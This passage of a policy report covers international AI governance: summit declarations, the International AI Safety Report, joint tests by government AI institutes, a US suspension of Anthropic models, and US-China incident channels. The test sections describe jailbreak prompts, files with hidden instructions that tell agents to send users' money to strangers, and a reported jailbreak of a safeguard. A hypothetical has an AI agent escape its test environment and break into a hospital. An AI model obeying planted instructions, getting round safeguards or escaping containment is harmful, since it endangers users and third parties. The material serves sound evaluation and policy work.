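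The endorsement can be reconciled with Kratsios's speech because the declaration gives no international body control over AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which also promises to respect national sovereignty. Governments mostly "take note" of new projects instead of committing to them. According to Brookings, Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said that the administration was working with Congress on a national one. He therefore objected to international control over AI more than to rules as such.

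Very little safety content remained in the declaration. In a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry, but they don't say what the systems should be secured against. The passage also introduces the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. This is the closest the declaration comes to common test methods, but no developer or government has to use it.

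Safety came up more often in the meetings around the summit. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the heads of international bodies. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said developers should occasionally slow down or pause to test their systems. Singapore planned to update its list of priorities for safety research, and Malaysia described a new safety network for South-East Asia.

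Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that he did not expect it to produce treaties, but that such events help informal coordination. That is plausible, but it is a weak argument for AI summits in particular. AI Safety Connect, the group behind the session, also holds meetings alongside the UN General Assembly, so officials could have much the same conversations there.

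### How the International AI Safety Report works

The International AI Safety Report has stayed focused on AI safety, the subject of the first summit, while later summit declarations have moved away from it. The countries at that first summit, held at Bletchley Park, asked for a common evidence base on general-purpose AI. The team published two shorter updates in late 2025, between the two full editions, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

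More than 30 writers summarised existing research for the second edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts of chapters, and then three groups reviewed a combined draft: senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an expert panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text.

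The report makes no policy recommendations, and the government panel gives only technical feedback on it. Because the panel doesn't approve the report, a government that dislikes a finding can argue against it but cannot veto it. The drawback of this independence is that no government has to accept the findings as its own.

The report's secretariat comes from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanked the British government for its operational support and for agreeing that the scientists should be completely independent. The report is therefore more vulnerable to a change in British policy than in American policy.

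### Who backed the 2026 edition

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 edition. The US nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated members, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States was the only country on the 2025 list to leave. China and every US ally on that list stayed.

Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final report, for reasons that are unclear. The November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025*) still counted 30 countries but did not name them. If the United States was one of them, it dropped out between then and February, around the time Trump ordered the US withdrawal from 66 international bodies.

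The United States backed the first edition of the report under President Biden but declined to back the 2026 edition. A general reluctance to back international reports of this kind seems a more likely reason than an objection to the content. Kraus writes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, but the 2026 edition should have been easier for them to accept than the first, because it covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the sections on bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright.

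### Did the evidence survive?

The report lost very little evidence when the US government stepped back. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other American universities helped write the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI, which is not listed as a reviewer for 2025, reviewed the 2026 edition. Company participation changed more on the Chinese side, where the developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition but is not listed for 2026.

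Much of the important evidence also originated with companies. The International AI Safety Report says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies' own security analyses supplied much of the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks. As with the UN panel, using this published material required no help from US officials.

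This was a mild test, however, because US officials still commented on drafts and the US government did not stop American researchers or companies from contributing. The report would suffer far more if developers stopped publishing their safety results or the government discouraged them from talking to foreign reviewers. Like the UN panel's report, it cannot replace confidential test results.

The evidence has had less effect on what the summits decide. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report, although both editions came out just before those meetings. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments (promises to take set precautions if a model reaches such a threshold). His government then hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration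 included neither. American backing might have given the findings more weight, but it would not have guaranteed them a place in the text, since the Paris statement left out the 2025 edition even though its panel included an American.

### Why safety faded from the declarations

The change has two main explanations. One is that the Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation led other governments to drop the subject. The other is that the hosts and the growing number of participants were more interested in adopting AI, attracting investment and sharing the technology with poorer countries.

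For Paris, the second explanation is stronger. Kraus points out that France began planning its summit well before Trump's election. In late 2023, France had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, while the French developer Mistral was growing and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was campaigning for lighter rules. On 7 February, four days before Vance spoke, EU governments received the text they were due to adopt (Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). American officials could have influenced earlier drafts, but if France removed safety language to win them over, it is odd that it kept the words they reportedly objected to.

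American influence is more plausible in New Delhi. The declaration no longer contained the words "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", and "open" appeared only in "open-source". Vaishnaw said that his government was trying to "maximize the number" of endorsements, which gave it a reason to leave out anything that Washington might refuse. But China, Russia, Iran and more than 80 other countries also had to accept the text, and some may have had their own objections. A draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already had the same passage on security and no mention of safety, so American diplomats did not remove the subject during the summit itself. The draft was marked "revised", and an earlier version could show whether the text once mentioned safety.

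A wider agenda does not by itself explain why safety disappeared. The Bletchley Declaration covered innovation, development and the digital divide alongside its warnings about catastrophic harm. The G7's membership did not grow, yet Kraus found that its leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", whereas G7 documents from the previous two years had discussed risks at some length. Developing countries' demands for access cannot explain that change. A new American president could explain it, but so could all seven governments' desire for growth and investment.

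The drafting records would be the best evidence for deciding between the explanations. If India's first draft included warnings about severe risks and American comments led to their removal, US influence was decisive. If the first draft had no such warnings, the hosts' own priorities matter more. The next summit, due in Switzerland in 2027, will provide another test. If the hosts propose strong language on severe risks and most governments accept it but the United States refuses, Washington is probably the main obstacle. If the United States stays away and the other governments still leave safety out, a US return would do little to bring the subject back.

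## The network of government AI safety institutes

Summit declarations call for trustworthy AI but don't explain how to measure it. Government AI safety institutes do most of the work of figuring that out. Ten members, each represented by a government agency, cooperate through a network that the US institute founded in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

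Specialists from the agencies meet alongside larger events, such as AI research conferences in San Diego and Seoul and the New Delhi summit. Between meetings they test models together and write guidance for other testers. Of the four tasks, the Network mainly contributes to common test methods. Its published work includes no arrangement for incident warnings or commitments to restraint.

The United States has stayed in the Network while opposing the UN's work on AI. On 13 February 2026, the day after the US voted against the UN panel's members, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, announced that the Network had agreed on a list of good practices for testing AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) justified American participation as a way to "promote innovation,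 reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### Why "safety" left the name

The Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. Britain took over as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers mentioned no particular danger and described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which they said would build public trust and help businesses adopt AI.

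The network's renaming could be read as a retreat from safety by its members. The trade publication MLex suggested this reading in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names.

The other reading is that the Network changed its name to keep the United States in. American participation in the joint tests had almost stopped by then. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each member's part in the three joint exercises the Network has published. The United States was one of three leaders in November 2024. In the February 2025 exercise it only commented on the analysis of cybersecurity tests, and it took no part in the July 2025 exercise. Yet the US institute hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. The administration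 had spent the year telling other governments to talk about opportunity instead of safety, so it could more easily defend a network for measurement than one for safety.

The timing supports the second reading, but there is no public evidence that the United States demanded the change, and Britain had its own reasons to want it. Both readings could also be true, since the members may have kept the United States in the Network by giving up some of their safety work. The joint tests before the change dealt with crime, fraud and cyberattacks. Since the change, the Network has published general guidance on measurement, and Adan and colleagues found no new joint exercise by October 2026.

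Some members have continued with smaller tests. In June 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which followed up a problem from the last joint exercise. They gave AI agents 12 routine office and web tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, to see whether the agents would reveal passwords or send internal information to outsiders. Members therefore continue to work on safety, but less of that work takes place under the Network's name.

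### A joint test, step by step

In the November 2024 pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The American institute found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second exercise examined this difference between languages more closely. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage. The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards still work when the user doesn't write in English, and whether another AI model can grade the answers reliably, which would be far cheaper than paying people to read them.

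The testers took 699 English prompts from three existing collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Some prompts asked for harmful help and others were innocent. The testers chose Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download, so they didn't need a developer's permission.

Singapore led the exercise and ran the prompts in all ten languages on its own testing software, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the runs in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing setups, to check whether the setup affected the results. Other institutes handled languages their staff knew, such as Cantonese and Farsi for Canada and Kiswahili for Kenya.

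The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. The Canadian team had to rewrite much of its Cantonese because the translation software kept switching to Mandarin. It also found that an accurately translated prompt can still be a bad test. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would be harmless there.

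A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People at the institutes then judged the same answers, following a guide that Singapore had written. When the two judgements differed, the person's counted.

The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The gap was largest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu at 15 per cent and Mandarin at 10.6 per cent. Usually the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The tested model advised the user to consult a lawyer but also explained what kind of hair sample would work. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

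On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Privacy was an exception, because both models protected it less well in English than in some other languages.

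These figures are only indicative. The institutes used a single run for each language, and most languages had few human graders. Vij and colleagues also do not disclose which model received which score, so a government could not use the results to choose between models. The exercise was more useful as a trial of the method. It showed that two institutes can ask the same questions and still get scores that can't be compared, because their translations, laws or graders differ.

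### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the Network's largest. Nine members tested AI agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the results. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages and simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send an email or transfer money without doing so. The tasks were of three kinds:

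- A malicious request, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- An innocent request with a trap. A file that the agent has to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, which the agent should ignore.
- An innocent request that is vague or carelessly risky. A user might ask the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask first.

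The larger of the two agents passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23 per cent. Even the best results were worse than those in the weakest category of the languages exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that safeguards designed for conversation protect less well when a model can act.

An agent failed a case if it did harm or refused an innocent request, and some agents failed because they couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks went wrong in this way. A pass rate of 23 per cent therefore does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 77 per cent of cases.

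Incompetence can also make an agent look safe. The smaller agent protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian testers suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A government that relies on a single score combining safety and skill could therefore overlook this risk.

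Grading was also harder. The two AI judges' grades differed from those of human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. A judge sometimes passed an agent that had started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it because it had already done part of the task.

The British institute led the other part of the exercise, on cyberattack skills. With the Australian institute and the EU's AI Office, it tested two openly released models on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench had 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode had 79 that proved much easier. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could read and write, for example, brought almost no extra successes.

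Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone spoiled four of the ten attempts. On Intercode, 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's showed signs of technical faults. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, but the scores may understate how well the models can hack, and a government that relied on them could underestimate how dangerous a model is.

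The United States did not take part in this exercise, but the testers used a version of Cybench that the US institute had published online. Other countries can use an agency's published tools, like its published research, even when the agency does not take part.

### Who runs the models

The institutes did not share the work in these exercises equally. According to Adan and colleagues, the institutes that led an exercise also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Singapore and Britain did so in all three exercises. Kenya's part grew between the second and third, from grading and analysing Kiswahili answers to writing ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules.

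Neither Kenya nor Canada has a record of running models in these exercises, so national income alone doesn't explain Kenya's position. The published reports don't show whether the two countries chose this role or lacked the means for a larger one. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

Their proposal would also make the results more reliable. In the agents exercise, the AI judges were least accurate in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice such errors had little control over the judges, and India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member. More members would therefore help with basic checks on a widely used model, but they would help less with tests that require secret material or a company's permission.

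### What the members agree on

The consensus text of February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists eight points of agreement. Testers should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best possible performance and its performance in ordinary use;
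- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and make the test conditions realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but the joint tests show why the members wrote it down. For instance, a tester would discover the misnamed file by reading transcripts.

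The members disagreed about whether every test needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also left open what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.

The Network, now called NAAIMES, published its first best-practice document in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for independent testers who use existing tests with automatic grading. It builds on a draft from the US institute, so the institute has shaped the common method even though it missed the last joint exercise.

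The guide advises testers who compare models to grade all answers in the same way, but to choose prompts according to what they want to learn. They should keep the prompt fixed to find out whether it works better on one model than on another. To find out the most that each model can do, they should adapt the prompt to each one, because a badly worded prompt can hide a dangerous ability. The guide also advises testers to check an AI judge against human graders on a sample of answers, a precaution that both joint exercises support.

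The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or tests of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. It also leaves out uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps someone with a task such as building a weapon more than an internet search would. These omitted tests provide the most evidence about severe harm. The members describe automatic tests as a starting point for new testers and refer readers to guidance on agents elsewhere, so the omissions don't prove a lack of interest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

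The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, and it sets no threshold above which a developer should hold a model back. Two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. The guide is voluntary, although members can promote it at home, as Australia did when its industry department published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

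Individual institutes have since published their own answers to some of the open questions. France's institute advises testers with little money to ask which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test whole systems under realistic conditions. These papers do not commit the network's other members to the same views.

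### What the Network cannot pass on

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by the Canadian institute published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness as a rule but would withhold two kinds of material from the public. One is anything that could help an attacker, such as working jailbreaks or test questions about making weapons. The other is a large share of ordinary test questions, because developers may train new models on published questions, and a high score would then mean little.

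The Canadian institute suggests that testers could send sensitive results securely to trusted bodies, including the members of the Network. This is one member's proposal and doesn't oblige the others to share anything. An institute that finds a serious weakness in a model still decides whom to tell, subject to any agreement with the developer.

The developer also decides who may test a closed model and how much testers may see. A government that joins the Network still needs an agreement with the developer, or with another government that has one, to examine an unreleased model.

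The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing by their AI safety institutes in April 2024, before the Network existed. In August 2024 the US institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a joint report on each. The tests covered skills relevant to biology, cyberattacks and software development.

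The first of these reports came out in the same month as the Network's pilot, in which the same two institutes and Singapore used a model that anyone could download. The smaller partnership did the most sensitive work, although the same American agency led both.

This division is probably hard to avoid. A company takes a commercial risk when it gives outsiders access to an unreleased model, and the risk grows with each additional government. Two institutes can also agree more easily than ten on how to protect secret test questions. But the other eight members depend on whatever those two choose to publish, unless they make their own agreements.

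### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed how easily it can interrupt foreign access to a model. On 9 June Anthropic began offering Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic intended Mythos 5, the same model with fewer of those safeguards, for approved users. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the company had previously limited access to its Mythos models to about 200 organisations, including the US government.

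On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to both models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (CADE, 2026) makes clear that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to comply immediately, but its older models stayed available.

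The government gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for the order. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Much of what is known about the order comes from Anthropic, which had a separate dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Digital Policy Alert's record of the measure, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), cites the company's statement as its source.

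The order was unusual because American export controls on AI had mostly covered chips and equipment. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

The Estonian technology site am.ee reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain, a US ally, as well as in the United States (*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). He saw this as a reason for Britain to depend less on foreign technology, and cited a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

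It is less clear whether allied safety institutes lost access. The order, as Anthropic quoted it, applied to "any foreign national" and made no exception for friendly governments. On that wording, a British tester with access to either model would have lost it unless the US government had made a separate arrangement. News reports from the first days neither mention such an arrangement nor rule it out. They were published before the suspension ended, so they don't show how long it lasted. Anthropic said at the time that it was trying to restore access as soon as possible.

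The episode is therefore weak evidence that Washington wants to stop allied institutes from testing American models, but stronger evidence that it can do so overnight without leaving the Network or breaking its rules. The Network had never promised its members access to models, so it had no commitment to enforce. A few weeks later its members, including the United States, met in Seoul and completed their guide to automatic testing. Cooperation on methods continued because it did not depend on access to the suspended models.

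A wider forum would not have protected that access unless the United States had agreed to guarantee it. An exemption for allied institutes in American export rules would do more, and two governments could negotiate it between themselves. Institutes can also keep testing models whose weights are public, because no one can recall the weights after release. But these models are not always the most capable, so a government that relied on them would learn about the newest risks later.

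### Who is outside

China is the most important country missing from the Network. The Network can test Chinese models whose weights are public, but it has no special access to unreleased ones. Chinese testers can read the Network's guide and use its open-source software even though China is not a member.

That could bring Chinese and Western methods somewhat closer together. But if Network members keep their best test questions private, as the Canadian institute recommends, outsiders will have the instructions without the questions. A Chinese and a British institute could then follow the same procedure on the same model, using different questions, and get scores that can't be compared. The same problem affects India and every other country outside the Network, though it matters most for China because of the models built there.

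Adding China as an eleventh member might not solve this. NIST presents the Network as a way to counter authoritarian influence, so the United States would probably object. The other members might also share less if they expected their test material to reach Beijing. Just Security's proposal that the institutes and China exchange data on cross-border harms would face the same distrust.

The two governments could still compare methods directly. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would not require China to join the Network or the other nine members to agree. It could start with methods that are already public, such as those for grading answers and reporting uncertainty, before either side had to reveal a private test or a weakness in one of its own models.

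## US-China channels, official and unofficial

Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices needs a channel between the two governments, and they have opened one twice. The first led to a single round of talks in 2024, and the second began in September 2026. By late November the two presidents had promised to keep talking, to warn each other of AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government had published rules for keeping these promises.

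### Geneva, Peru and the lapse of 2025

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Chinese commentators linked the talks to trade from the beginning. They urged the United States to stop suppressing China's technology companies and cooperate instead, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2023).

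The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials protested against US restrictions on their country's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. Neither government explained why, but they plainly wanted to discuss different things. US controls on chip exports were a main grievance for China, but the United States regards them as a matter of national security and did not want to negotiate them in a meeting about safety. The approaching US election probably also gave Beijing a reason to wait for the next president.

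Xi and Biden still reached one agreement on AI, at their last meeting in Peru in November 2024. *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, an article in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, quotes the White House statement. The leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

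The statement is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to analyse an attack for a commander, and a mistaken analysis could push a human towards a terrible decision. The statement also gives neither side a way to check that the other complies. It was easy to make, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its weapons.

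Pravda noted at the time that the statement might not lead to further talks. The Trump administration took office two months later and, as Sullivan said, showed little interest in continuing them. But neither government has renounced the nuclear statement. Such a principle can last a year without meetings, but officials have to keep talking to exchange warnings or test methods.

### The talks resume under trade officials

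Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the same spring that Anthropic's Mythos model revived official interest in AI risk. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that this summit and the September one in Washington led to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The specific arrangements date from September.

Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) reported that the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. During this eighth round of their trade talks, He and Bessent also discussed AI. China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

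Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks. The trade officials meet regularly, so they can return to AI without a new political decision each time. But they also bargain over tariffs, chips and rare earths, and a quarrel over any of these could delay the work on AI.

Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington at the end of that week. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own on 26 September. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the usual term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the ministry, when asked about the change, said it respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the question further.

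Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, which nobody has yet built. By that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so it probably does not intend that limit, but a definition would remove the doubt. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

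Chinese state media soon described a more detailed agenda. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and in unofficial talks. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished its article. A person close to the Chinese negotiators explained that time had been very short in September, so both countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article proposed that they should:

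- agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
- decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report;
- give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

The second proposal goes well beyond the September announcements because it would require governments to communicate, not just give them a way to do so. According to the article, governments also need reports to build a record of cases, without which they cannot learn how the risks are changing.

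Bessent set out the American plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Besides the exchange of testing practices, he wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in control of the technology and how to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

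### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the clearest announcements came from Washington afterwards. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails, the two of us". He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

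BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) summarizes Trump's NBC interview second-hand. Trump reportedly spoke of "minimum guardrails" but admitted that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, which may explain why the details are missing.

Bessent described a more specific understanding on the same day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the agreement holds, it extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to other forces.

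But Bessent gave two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, a human must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The first would apply to a single drone choosing its target, while the second might let a commander approve a whole campaign and leave the individual strikes to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same problem and notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

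Xi's own request was more general. He wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

The working-level exchange promised for November was a separate event. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, a date no other report gives. Their teams had met in person and online to prepare the agenda and participant list, again under the trade mechanism. Neither government is known to have announced any results, so the exchange is not yet evidence that the channel works.

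The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This proposal is more ambitious than either government's stated plans. Bessent's exchange of testing practices could lead to such a discussion, but comparing how each country tests a model is far easier than agreeing to prohibit its release until it passes.

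### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes its test environment and breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. For a warning to reach the hospital, the company has to notice, work out that its own agent is responsible and tell the US government. A US official then has to judge the event serious enough to report and decide how much to disclose. Someone in Beijing has to receive the message, understand it and contact the hospital. A delay at any step can make the warning useless.

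VOA collected experts' views on these steps. Triolo's requirements, plus a named office on each side and rules for sensitive details, make a total of five. As far as is publicly known, the two governments have very little of this in place.

| Requirement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report to their government | California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. There is no known general federal duty | Network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents. There is no known general duty for other failures of AI models |
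| A threshold for notifying the other country | None published | None published |
| A named office at each end | None announced | None announced |
| Technical staff | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but has no announced role in the channel | The China AI Safety and Development Association links research institutes, but has no announced role in the channel |
| Protection of sensitive details | No published rules | No published rules |

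The governments could have settled some of these points privately. Keeping the technical details secret would be reasonable, but companies cannot follow a reporting threshold they do not know about.

The threshold is hard to set because an AI incident can take many forms. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term includes a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would keep the number of messages manageable, but it would exclude an AI agent that enters a sensitive network without doing damage, which the network's owner could easily mistake for spying.

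His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government whose company has made a mistake wants the other side to know that it did not order an attack, while a government that did order one will say nothing or lie. The channel could still help with attacks by criminals, which both governments have some interest in stopping.

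The recipient must also have a reason to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Technical evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, would be more convincing than a bare denial, but it could also reveal how the company builds its systems or how the victim defends its network. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect such information.

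They could begin with a message containing only the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and a statement that the company has shut the agent down. Technical staff could then decide what further evidence to exchange. Sisson adds that an incident involving nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both presidents, so the office that runs the channel needs a way to pass such messages upwards immediately.

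A channel can also carry questions. A Chinese agency that discovers an unexplained intrusion could ask whether an American company has lost control of an agent, even if no company has noticed anything. This would partly make up for weak reporting laws if the American office can get answers from developers quickly. It would not help with an intrusion that neither side has noticed.

Finally, a crisis channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. The line worked, but China's government did not want to talk. An office with technical staff and a duty to reply may be more likely to keep answering than a minister, because an engineer's answer about a rogue program carries less political meaning. This is a reason to run the channel through safety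 institutes or cyber agencies, and to test it with routine messages before a crisis.

### What rivals can share without helping each other compete

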